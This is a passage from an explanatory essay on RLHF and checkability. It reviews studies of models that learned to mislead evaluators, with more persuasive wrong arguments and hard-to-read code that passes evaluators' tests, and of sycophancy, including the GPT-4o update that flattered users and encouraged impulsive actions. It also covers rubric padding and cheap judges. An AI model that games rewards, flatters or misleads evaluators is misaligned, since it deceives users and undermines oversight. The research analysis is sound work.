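The trained models' wrong answers had more consistent arguments and more persuasive invented evidence. Their wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, which made them hard to read, so evaluators relied on running their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed 27% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58% for the original model's. But the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the original model's failed the first one.

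As a check, Wen and colleagues trained models on the true reward. Correctness then improved and the false-positive rate rose much less, which suggests that the imperfect proxy was responsible, rather than PPO itself. They also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. The method they used had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own model.

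Wen and colleagues concluded that misleading behavior can emerge from standard RLHF, without anyone designing the rewards, data or prompts to produce it.

### What the code showed

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) dispute that the process was standard. They had planned to build on the experiment but noticed that their copy of the trained question-answering model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. Even before RLHF, the model answered "B" to 88.5% of questions.

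They found that the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average story length. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, it judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models scored each argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself, without any of the story.

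The model therefore usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognize it. Training could reward almost nothing except more persuasive arguments.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the proxy reward increased. In the original experiment, accuracy had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

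Next they removed the story from the reward model's input and again shortened it for the policy, while keeping the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but they no longer saw reward hacking, which they defined as the proxy reward rising while accuracy fell. That definition is fairly narrow because it excludes a model that becomes much more persuasive without becoming less accurate, which is roughly what the original human evaluations had found.

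The rerun also covered only one of the three settings and included no new human evaluations, so we don't know whether the repaired model's remaining wrong answers would fool more people. For programming, Chandna and colleagues checked the data but didn't retrain the model. About a third of the problem descriptions had been cut off because they were too long. Programs were also limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code.

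Wen and colleagues replied that the reward models' flaws were part of the design. They argued that people with limited time can't check every answer against a long story, so a reward model that can't see the story represents realistic supervision. They also pointed to earlier experiments in which judges couldn't see the whole story. Chandna and colleagues respond that those judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations, and that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentions leaving out the story. An appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the story. But it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, although the policy saw part of it, so readers could hardly have known that the reward model saw none.

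The reply is partly reasonable, because people often judge answers without reading the source. But the evaluators in this experiment had the passage and three minutes to consult it, so the reward models lacked much more information than the people they stood in for. Realistic supervision also doesn't explain why the policy was given so little of the story, since someone who asks an assistant about a document would normally supply it.

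### What survives

The question-answering results are no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. They still support the narrower conclusion that arguments trained to persuade a reward model that lacked the story also persuaded people who had it. This wasn't guaranteed, since a policy can exploit a reward model with outputs that people would immediately reject. The re-examination didn't repeat the human evaluations, so it doesn't overturn this finding.

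The programming result is stronger. Most of the problem descriptions were complete, and the proxy reward was informative about correctness, since a program that fails a simple test is wrong. Shortened inputs may have contributed to the effect, but they seem unlikely to explain most of it. Because the proxy was a pair of tests rather than a reward model fitted to comparisons, the experiment shows what can happen when training relies on a weak check, but not how often learned reward models cause the same problem.

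The original experiment and the rerun are both consistent with training reinforcing whatever behavior earns reward most easily. When the model and the reward model both had access to the story, the model could score well by answering correctly. When neither had access, the main option left was persuasion. The risk of training a model to mislead should therefore be highest on tasks where evaluators can't check the answer and the model can't easily find it, and much lower where the model can often succeed honestly.

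### Sycophancy

The best-documented example outside these experiments is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they're wrong. It can arise when evaluators don't notice the error, for example because they share the user's misconception. But evaluators may also see the error and prefer the agreeable answer anyway, perhaps because it seems kinder. Giving them more information would help only if they hadn't noticed the error.

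Early evidence came from a 2023 study of Anthropic preference data by Sharma and colleagues. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), they found that evaluators tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that training against preference models sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes this worse. Suppose a user's question contains a false belief, and the model endorses it with probability p before training. Under the ideal policy from the RLHF objective, that probability changes by

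p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over answers that endorse the belief, m₀ is the same average over answers that correct it, and Z is the average over all answers. Sycophancy rises if m₁ is larger than m₀.

For example, if answers that endorse a false belief always score 0.5 more than answers that correct it, and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by about 2.72. A model that endorsed the belief half the time before training would do so 73% of the time afterward, while one that endorsed it 1% of the time would rise only to about 2.7%. The same biased reward therefore does much less harm when the model already gives the right answer consistently.

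The reward can favor agreement even if evaluators don't prefer it on every pair, but preferring it on most pairs isn't always enough. At least when optimization is light and choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the direction of the bias depends on the average log-odds of choosing the endorsing answer. A few errors that evaluators reliably reject can therefore outweigh a mild preference for agreement. Suppose evaluators choose the endorsing answer 60% of the time on nine pairs out of ten, but choose the correction 99% of the time on the tenth. The average log-odds of choosing endorsement is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10, or about −0.09, so the reward slightly favors correction.

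Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favor agreement with the user. They added a user's mistaken suggestion to factual questions, generated 64 answers per prompt that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored the answers with the reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers endorsing the mistake had the higher average score.

They then sampled several answers per prompt from an ordinary model and kept the one with the highest score. Sampling more answers made the selected answer more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the reward favored agreement, and less likely on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the same model before RLHF, even though the reward favored correction on most prompts. This can happen if a small number of sycophantic answers score high enough to outweigh a lower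 average.

These results show that a preference-trained reward can favor a false answer even when the correct answer is available for comparison. They don't measure how sycophantic today's deployed assistants are, because they come from public reward models scoring answers that were produced under instructions to endorse or correct the mistake.

### Paid annotators and users

The clearest case from a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this reward, combined with other changes, had weakened the main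 reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The usual measures of approval didn't reveal the problem. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. None of its release checks tested specifically for sycophancy.

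The episode is good evidence that approval can rise while quality falls. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and didn't publish an experiment that separated their effects. In an earlier explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

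Users' ratings differ from paid annotators' comparisons, so this is not a direct test of training on the latter. A developer can train annotators, give them sources and time, and pay them for accuracy. Users rate answers to their own questions, often before they know whether the advice will work. They may also reward an answer for making them feel better, which is a reasonable basis for liking it but a poor measure of whether it's true.

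Chandna and colleagues make a similar distinction. They accept that optimizing user feedback has given deployed systems incentives to mislead people, but think the evidence from Wen and colleagues reveals little about ordinary training on annotators' judgments. The distinction isn't completely clear, because the general reward model in Wen and colleagues' experiment was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, where users also judge answers to their own prompts.

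Shapira and colleagues predict, but have not tested, that reward models will be more sycophantic when the same people write the prompts and judge the answers. Someone whose prompt contains a misconception probably holds that misconception and will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it, while an independent evaluator might not. A developer could test the prediction by having each prompt's author and an independent annotator judge the same pairs of answers, then training a separate reward model on each set of judgments.

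## Checkability: when judging an output is easier than producing it

Preference training relies on judging being easier than producing. This is much truer of some tasks than of others.

Checkability is how easily and reliably a given evaluator or program can tell good outputs from bad ones. It depends partly on how long checking takes. A student given a week might find nearly every bug in a short program, but collecting thousands of comparisons that way would take too long for any developer. A good set of tests can check the same program in seconds.

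A task that is easy to check may be easy or hard to do. A completed sudoku and the sum of two 900-digit numbers are both straightforward to check, but solving the sudoku takes much more work than checking it, while adding the numbers takes about as much. The addition example comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei's post *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), which is about tasks that take much less effort to check than to solve.

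A task can have an objective answer and still be hard to check. Whether eating only bison and broccoli improves people's health has an objective answer, but Wei points out that finding it would take years. A reader can judge in a minute whether they enjoy a poem, even though the answer is subjective.

Checkability is harder to separate from evaluator expertise, because both affect how often the evaluator is right. Changing one thing at a time helps. Two people differ in expertise if one judges the same answers more accurately than the other, while tasks differ in checkability if the same person judges one, such as sudoku grids, more accurately than another, such as legal arguments. An answer key makes a mathematics problem more checkable without teaching the evaluator any mathematics.

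The blog post *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes problems that come with their own check, such as a coding task with tests included, from problems that developers can check only because they hold privileged information. An answer key to old competition problems, for example, lets developers train a model on competition mathematics, but it doesn't help anyone check the model's work on a new problem.

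### Verifier's law

Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei calls this "verifier's law" and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Human comparisons meet few of the five conditions Wei lists for a task to be easy to train on, and fitting a reward model to the comparisons helps with only some of those conditions.

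| Condition | A person comparing two outputs | A reward model fitted to the comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Depends on the task | No change |
| Checking takes seconds | Often takes minutes | Yes |
| Many solutions can be checked at once | Only by hiring more people | Yes |
| The verdict closely tracks quality | Depends on the evaluator | Less random error, same shared error |
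| Solutions can be ranked by degree | Only two at a time | Yes |

A reward model is therefore a way to make slow judgments fast, plentiful and graded, though it inherits evaluators' disagreements and shared errors.

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei acknowledges that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular. That leaves few such benchmarks for comparison, and progress on them would be difficult to measure. The benchmark results show that AI does well on checkable tasks, but they are weaker evidence that it does badly on the rest.

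A better argument is that fast, accurate checks let developers run many training updates, each with a lot of information about what worked. The post's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions to a problem, scores them and builds on the best. One of its problems, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1, meets all five conditions. But AlphaEvolve only has to find one excellent solution to one problem, while preference training has the harder goal of producing a model that does well on prompts nobody has scored.

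The law also covers ways to make tasks easier to check. Developers can do some of the checking work in advance, for example by writing tests that cover most of what a program should do. Such preparation doesn't always make checking trivial. For the request "Name a Dutch soccer player," a list of famous players would help, but someone would still have to look up less famous ones.

### When checking is harder than producing

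Some outputs are harder to check than to produce. Wei notes that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that the intuition that checking is easier comes from a biased sample of problems. Computer scientists spend a lot of time on NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most of them believe that some NP problems are much harder to solve than to check. But these problems were chosen because their solutions are easy to check, so this gap is not very surprising.

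Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Writing one is trivial, since a program that prints a single word will do, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it stops.

Several replies to the post object that the producer should have to supply evidence. If the program comes with a proof that it stops, the checker only has to read the proof, and can reject any program whose proof is too hard to follow. The software newsletter Computer Things describes even simpler evidence, the number of steps the program takes to stop. The checker can run the program for that many steps and see whether it has stopped.

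This suggests that developers can make a task easier to check by asking the model to include material such as sources or worked steps. But this material can also persuade evaluators to accept wrong answers, as the model's arguments did in the question-answering experiment by Wen and colleagues.

Another reply is that people who delegate work don't need to judge every borderline case. Someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall can ask for a taller pile instead of measuring one that is barely above six inches. In a standard preference comparison, evaluators can't ask for a clearer case, and one output wins even if they can't assess either. They could get some of the same benefit by consistently preferring outputs they can understand.

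Wentworth thinks adversaries are the main difficulty. The checker has to be ready for every trick, because a producer who wants to fool them needs only one that works. Writing secure software is easier than verifying that someone else's software is secure, partly because the writer can stick to methods they understand well.

In response, a commenter points out that a security flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has found it, so people could have AI systems look for flaws in each other's work. The commenter had looked at entries to a contest for C programs that appear innocent but misbehave, and found that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them. Wentworth answers that such a search would also miss flaws nobody can recognize, so failing to see any is weak evidence that they're rare. Another commenter adds that a helper who reports flaws can't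 tell you when there are none left.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth attributes much of a wider disagreement with Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on Atari games and simulated robots, to this question. Wentworth describes Christiano as thinking that verifying solutions is generally easy. Wentworth thinks most household goods have flaws that buyers never notice, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. A commenter replies that buyers have limited time and that relying on other people's work still brings enormous benefits.

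Both can be right, because a refrigerator can be far better than anything its owner could build and still have faults its owner would have paid to avoid. Preference training favors the optimists, because it only has to improve on the reference model, which is much easier than finding every fault.

Training can make a model's errors harder to detect even if the model doesn't intend to fool anyone. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, for example, wrong programs became more convincing after training. Developers who measure checkability only on the original model's outputs will therefore tend to overestimate how easy the trained model's outputs are to check.

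### The generation-verification gap

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a checker can contribute. It weights each of a model's outputs according to the checker's score. The generation-verification gap is the average true quality of the outputs after weighting minus their average true quality before. The simplest weighting keeps the outputs that the checker accepts and discards the rest.

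Suppose a model answers correctly 40% of the time, and its checker accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 32 of the 40 correct ones and 18 of the 60 wrong ones. Of these 50 accepted answers, 64% are correct, which is 24 percentage points higher than the model's original 40%.

The relative gap divides this improvement by the largest improvement possible. The model had 60 points to gain and gained 24, so its relative gap is 0.40. (With many prompts, Song and colleagues calculate this for each prompt and then average.)

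The next table changes the starting accuracy and the share of wrong answers accepted. The checker still accepts 80% of correct answers.

| Correct before (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Correct after (%) | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 64 | 24 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 50 | 52 | 12 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 30 | 96 | 6 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 30 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.02 |

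The gap is zero when wrong answers are as convincing as correct ones, however many answers the checker examines, and negative when wrong answers are more convincing. The last row has the same checker as the first, but its gap is tiny because there are so few correct answers to keep.

This pattern resembles the one in the ideal RLHF policy because Song and colleagues treat RLHF as a special case in which each output gets the weight exp(r/β). Outputs weighted this way follow exactly the distribution that maximizes the RLHF objective. When a reward model does the checking, the generation-verification gap is the increase in true reward that perfect training would produce.

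For a single prompt, a little algebra gives

gap = covariance(weight, true quality) / average weight

In the worked example, the average weight is 0.5 because the checker accepts half the answers. The covariance is 0.32 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12, and dividing it by the average weight gives 0.24. Perfect training therefore succeeds on a prompt whenever the weights and true quality are positively correlated across the outputs the model produces.

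How well this checker scores this model's outputs, and how much those outputs vary in quality, determine the gap. The formula has no term for how hard the task is to do, though a positive gap is more likely when checking is much easier than solving.

### Models that check their own answers

Song and colleagues measured the gap for models that checked their own answers. They sampled 128 answers to each question and had the model assess each one in one of several ways, such as estimating the probability that it was correct or writing out some reasoning and then giving a score from 1 to 10. They used base models, which have had pretraining but no instruction or preference training. The experiments used no human comparisons, so they test the checker's contribution rather than preference training as a whole.

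The results for Qwen-2 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, show why the relative gap is useful. In these runs, the model reasoned before scoring.

| Model size (parameters) | Correct before (%) | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8 | 2.8 | 0.10 |
| 7 billion | 76.4 | 2.0 | 0.14 |
| 72 billion | 81.7 | 2.1 | 0.14 |

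The absolute gap didn't grow steadily with model size, because larger models had fewer mistakes left to remove, but they removed a larger share of them. With some checking methods, the relative gap rose roughly in line with the logarithm of pretraining compute. This pattern was absent in two of the three families of instruction-tuned models tested, which matters because preference training often starts from such models.

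The researchers also paired models with different checkers. The gap widened with a stronger checker and narrowed with a stronger answering model. They attribute the narrowing to the stronger model's errors being harder to detect. When a small model checked a larger one, the gap wasn't always positive. Human evaluators could face the same problem, since the models they judge keep improving while their own ability to check mostly stays the same.

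Combining checks sometimes helped. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, two checks gave gaps of 5.3 and 2.8 points separately and 7.7 points when an answer had to pass both, evidently because they made different mistakes.

On trivia questions, no model gained even one point, although the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned a fact or didn't, so checking its answer requires the same knowledge as giving it. On this task they had the models estimate the probability that an answer was correct without reasoning first, so other ways of checking might have done somewhat better.

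The sudoku results suggest that a task can be easy to check in theory even if a particular model can't check it. The puzzles were only four squares by four, and checking a solution means looking for repeated numbers in rows, columns and blocks, yet most models gained nothing. Of the five base models with 70 billion parameters or more, three improved and two got slightly worse. The biggest gain was for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, which went from about 9% correct to 26%. The researchers guess that the models had seen plenty of mathematics being checked during pretraining but very little sudoku.

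Repeating the process brought diminishing returns. When the researchers fine-tuned models on the answers the models had accepted, then had them answer and check again, the gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds. It shrank at about the same rate in models of different sizes. Some of the early improvement was superficial, because the smaller models had only learned to put their answers in the required format.

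The models' answers also became less varied. After several rounds, a model was more likely to be right on one attempt but less likely to find the right answer at least once in many attempts. This didn't happen when the researchers replaced the model's own judgments with the known answers, but it still happened when a much larger model did the checking. The loss of variety therefore seems to come from the model gradually settling on wrong answers that the checker accepts, rather than from filtering itself.

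### Recognizing a fact and recalling it

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) complicates the finding that there is no gap between judging and producing answers to factual questions. It distinguishes factual gaps from computational ones, as in sudoku, and aesthetic ones, where someone recognizes great writing they couldn't produce. Factual gaps are the easiest to trace to particular training data.

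Researchers invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease, and fine-tuned eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on sentences stating them. They asked each model to answer questions about the facts ("What is the cure?") and to judge correct and incorrect suggested answers. The models learned to judge the answers before they could supply them. The gap usually closed with more training.

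The gap between judging and producing answers opened again when the researchers continued training on unrelated facts. The models' ability to supply the original answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly. In another test, the researchers changed the answers partway through training. The models switched to supplying the new answer but still accepted the old one, which nothing in the new sentences had marked as wrong.

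Larger commercial models showed similar patterns in 2026. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right about 50% of the time when asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. When asked to judge proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Such gaps between producing and judging an answer appeared mainly for facts with moderate coverage online. Models could do neither for the most obscure facts, and did both well for the best-known ones.

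If GPT 5.4 judged its own answers equally well, keeping only those it accepted would raise its accuracy from 50% to about 87%. But Davidson and colleagues mostly tested models on wrong answers from other sources. A model may be much worse at rejecting its own wrong answers, because those are the ones it already rates as plausible. That would explain why Song and colleagues, who had models judge their own answers, got different results. Differences in the models and in how well known the facts were could also explain some of the contrast. Preference training depends on the checker's accuracy on the policy's own mistakes.

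### Why online training beats offline training

The difference between judging and producing may also explain why online training, in which a reward model scores fresh outputs, usually beats offline training on a fixed set of preference pairs. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that online training should have no advantage in theory.

All the information about what people want is in their comparisons. Fitting a reward model to those comparisons can lose some of that information but can't add any. Using the reward model to score new outputs doesn't add any human judgments either.

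Swamy and colleagues turn this into a theorem. DPO looks for the policy whose implied reward best explains the comparisons. RLHF first looks for the reward that best explains them, then for the policy that is optimal under that reward. If the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of rewards, and training finds the best solution each time, both methods produce the same policy regardless of the amount of data.

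To test this, the researchers trained Pythia language models to summarize Reddit posts, using human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. Online and offline training started with the same model and used the same comparisons and DPO loss. For the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher. The difference stayed about the same when the researchers used fewer comparisons.

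Several possible explanations did not fully account for online training's advantage over offline training. The number of training steps couldn't be responsible, because it was the same for both methods. If extra samples made the search for a good policy easier, adding more prompts should have helped, but nearly tripling them barely changed the result. Reward models might make better use of varied data, yet online training still improved the offline-trained model when all the comparisons came from a single source. Reward models generalized better to unfamiliar summaries, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which left open why they learned more from the same data.

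The remaining explanation is that a good reward is simpler than a good policy, and neural networks can learn simpler things from less data. For example, someone judging a summary may only need to check that it includes the main point and makes nothing up, while someone writing one has to get every word right. Offline training searches among all possible policies, whereas online training first finds a fairly simple reward and then searches only among policies that do well under it. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked good summaries about as well as larger ones did, which supports this explanation.

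This explanation makes a prediction. If judging is no simpler than producing, online training should lose its advantage. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- They shortened the summaries to two words, which makes writing one almost as simple as judging it. GPT-4o supplied the comparisons. Online training improved on the offline-trained model by only about 1 point.
- They kept summaries at full length but changed the reward to ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the output in the same order. Judging by this standard requires knowing the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it out. Online training brought no improvement.

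These are good tests because the explanation could have failed them, but they don't isolate the difference between judging and producing. Two-word summaries also involve fewer steps and far fewer possible outputs. With ROUGE-L, the reward model has to predict the content of a reference summary, so its scores may have been too inaccurate to help. The effect sizes also aren't directly comparable, because both tests started from an offline-trained model, while the 10 to 12 points came from online training that started from a model with no preference training.

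### Other explanations for the same results

There may be another reason why reward models learn more than policies from the same comparisons. A policy trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model, using the reward implied by the DPO loss. These implicit reward models tend to rank answers less accurately than ordinary ones. One suggested explanation is that an implicit reward model has to learn to produce good answers as well as recognize them.

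In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show that a model can learn to judge outputs without learning to produce them. They trained models to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are hard to find but easy to check. The implicit reward model chose the valid route over an invalid one 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the ordinary reward model, but it couldn't produce a single valid route.

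The implicit reward, like the DPO loss, measures change in probability relative to the starting model, so a correct answer that started with a probability of one in a billion can have a high reward and still almost never appear.

Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness of implicit reward models to their sensitivity to exact wording. Making one phrasing of an answer more likely can make another phrasing of the same answer less likely. They trained models to prefer replies that agreed with a statement over replies that disagreed, then reworded the replies. Ordinary reward models still ranked every pair correctly, while implicit ones ranked only about 2% correctly.

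This doesn't refute Swamy and colleagues, who claim that policies need more data, not that they must learn to produce good outputs before they can judge them. But it might explain the same results. Two-word summaries leave less room for rewording, and ROUGE-L rewards exact words, so sensitivity to wording should do less harm in both tests. Comparing the methods on a task with long outputs, many acceptable phrasings and a reward as complex as the policy would help separate the two explanations.

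The theorem's assumptions also might not hold. Shi and colleagues show that online DPO can outperform both RLHF and offline DPO when the reward model and policy can represent the same reward functions but not the true one. Online training could therefore have some advantage even on tasks where judging an output is no simpler than producing it.

Whichever explanation is right, it concerns online training's advantage over offline training, not whether preference training works on a task at all. In the ROUGE-L test, a second pass of offline training raised the score slightly, even though online training added nothing. Conversely, if evaluators simply prefer longer answers, online training would probably exploit that preference better than offline training without improving the answers.

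## Partly checkable tasks: rubrics, model judges and tests that can be gamed

Online training strengthens whatever the checker rewards, so the result depends on how much of the task the check covers. On most useful tasks, the check covers only part of what makes an answer good. A doctor can quickly confirm that an answer about a feverish baby recommends urgent care, but needs much longer to decide whether the whole answer is good advice. A program can confirm that code works on 20 test inputs, but not that it works on every other input.

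### From a vague quality to a list of criteria

A rubric is a list of explicit criteria for judging an output. Developers now use rubrics to train language models. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of detail. A holistic judgment gives one overall verdict, as a standard preference comparison does. An analytic rubric scores several qualities separately, such as accuracy and tone. An atomic rubric breaks quality down into yes-or-no questions.

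The judge is usually another language model, because a single training run can need around a million verdicts. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, combine the verdicts with a formula from HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations that each come with their own rubric:

reward = Σ wⱼvⱼ / (sum of the positive weights)

Here vⱼ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is that criterion's weight. Criteria that describe something harmful have negative weights.

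Suppose a parent asks what to do about a two-month-old baby with a fever, and the rubric has three criteria:

- The answer tells the parent to get medical help urgently (+7).
- It explains how to take a baby's temperature (+3).
- It suggests giving aspirin, which is dangerous for children (−5).

An answer that does all three gets (7 + 3 − 5)/10 = 0.5. A shorter answer that only tells the parent to get help gets 7/10 = 0.7, so training would favor the shorter one.

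Someone with no medical training might not know which answer gives better medical advice, but they can easily check whether an answer suggests aspirin. An expert writes the rubric once, and a much less expert judge can then apply it to thousands of answers.

But the judge checks only the listed criteria, so an answer that also invents a drug interaction loses no points. A judge without accurate information on how to take a baby's temperature may give 3 points for a wrong explanation. People also still have to choose the weights, and mistakes there can be hard to foresee. If the rubric's writer adds a fourth criterion, worth 3 points, for a reassuring tone, training would favor a warm, thorough answer that dangerously suggests aspirin (8/13 ≈ 0.62) over the short, safe answer (7/13 ≈ 0.54).

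Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, deal with this problem by marking some criteria as essential and giving any answer that fails one of them a total score of zero. They also use programs to check every criterion that a program can check, and a model judge for criteria that depend on meaning. In their experiments, models answered questions about images. If a criterion concerns the time on a clock, for example, one model extracts the time stated in the answer and a program compares it with the correct time. The extracting model isn't shown the correct time, because it might copy that instead of reading the answer.

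Across three sets of training data, this approach beat ordinary training with verifiable rewards by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average over 15 benchmarks. The gain is modest, but it shows that a task can be partly checkable.

### How accurate does a check have to be?

A scoring error that does little harm in an evaluation can do a lot in training because, as Yu and colleagues put it, a systematic error becomes an incentive. If a judge slightly overrates confident answers, a benchmark score based on its verdicts will be slightly off, but a model trained on those verdicts can learn to sound confident.

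Random errors do much less harm because they narrow the reward gap between right and wrong outputs without reversing it. Plesner and two colleagues had earlier flipped the verdicts of coding tests at random and found that error rates of up to 20% changed the final result by only about 1 point.

Real judges' errors aren't random, so Plesner and colleagues then tested them. They screened 52 models as graders, selected 12, and used them to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on HealthBench. They also trained the 8-billion-parameter model on legal and financial questions from PRBench, a similar benchmark for professional work.

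The training algorithm was GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt (eight in this case) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Three expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, then graded the trained models' answers to new questions. The same three models were the standard for measuring the cheaper judges' accuracy.

The next table shows some of the results on HealthBench's hard questions. F1 measures how closely a judge agrees with the three expensive models about which criteria an answer met, and 1 is perfect agreement.

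| Judge used in training | F1 | 8B model's score | 4B model's score | 1.7B model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Training with the two open-weight Gemma judges produced the best 8-billion-parameter models on these questions. LFM2's verdicts matched those of the expensive models only 52% of the time, which is about chance level. Training with LFM2 as the judge badly harmed the smallest model, whose average answer shrank from 808 tokens early in training to about one token by step 49.

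The largest model still improved somewhat with LFM2 as its judge, but LFM2's verdicts may not have been informative. Other researchers have found that some Qwen models improve even with random rewards, apparently because of quirks in the training algorithm and because test questions had leaked into the training data.

Qwen3 8B agreed with the expensive models as often as Gemma 4 26B did, but all three models trained on its verdicts, including Qwen3 8B itself, ended up worse than they started. Self-judging can't be the whole explanation, because the two smaller models also got worse. Plesner and colleagues don't know the cause.

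Agreement can be misleading partly because GRPO uses only the differences in score between answers to the same prompt. If a judge wrongly gives all eight answers credit for the same criterion, its eight mistakes cancel out, but a single mistake on the criterion that separates the best answer from the rest can reverse the ranking. Even an accurate judge may provide little training signal if it gives nearly the same score to every answer the model is likely to produce. The researchers also measured agreement on a fixed set of answers, so a judge's accuracy could have been quite different on the answers the models produced later in training.

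Cheap judges did well on average. Gemma 4 26B cost $0.45 per thousand tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6, which graded each criterion separately and more carefully. Across all three subjects, the 8-billion-parameter models trained with Gemma 4 26B scored 1 point (out of 100) below those trained with the best judge in each setting, and achieved 95% of the available improvement. Models trained with the cheapest judge that had at least 80% accuracy in each setting scored 2.7 points below the best on average, but 6.2 points below on the full set of health questions, where they achieved less than half of the available improvement.

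These averages are slightly inflated because the researchers picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing how well it had trained the models. Nobody trained a model with the three most expensive graders, so the best judge in the comparison may not be the best possible one. The researchers also didn't repeat runs under controlled conditions to measure how much the scores varied by chance.

The study wasn't designed to detect gaming either. On the legal and financial questions, the average answer grew from around 2,000 tokens to about 4,900 with every judge, just below the limit of 5,000. The longer answers may have been more complete, but most criteria reward an answer for including something, so a model can also gain points by including as much as possible. The three expensive graders used the same rubrics and would probably have rewarded that too.

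The results are good evidence that developers don't need the most expensive judge. But they don't show that training generally works despite a judge's errors, because the cheap judges that succeeded were fairly accurate, and training with a judge that had decent overall agreement still ruined three models.

### Training without a programmatic check

Someone still has to decide what a rubric should include, which is hard for tasks like writing a short story. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can improve at such tasks without human judgments, new data or a stronger model to learn from.

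Their method relies on a model being better at recognizing a good story than at writing one. The policy writes several stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compares them in pairs. A story's reward on a criterion, such as whether the plot is coherent, is the share of comparisons it wins.

Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the older ones share the other half equally. With five criteria, each of the four older ones gets 12.5%. Shifting the weights is meant to give the policy less time to learn the judge's weaknesses on any one criterion.

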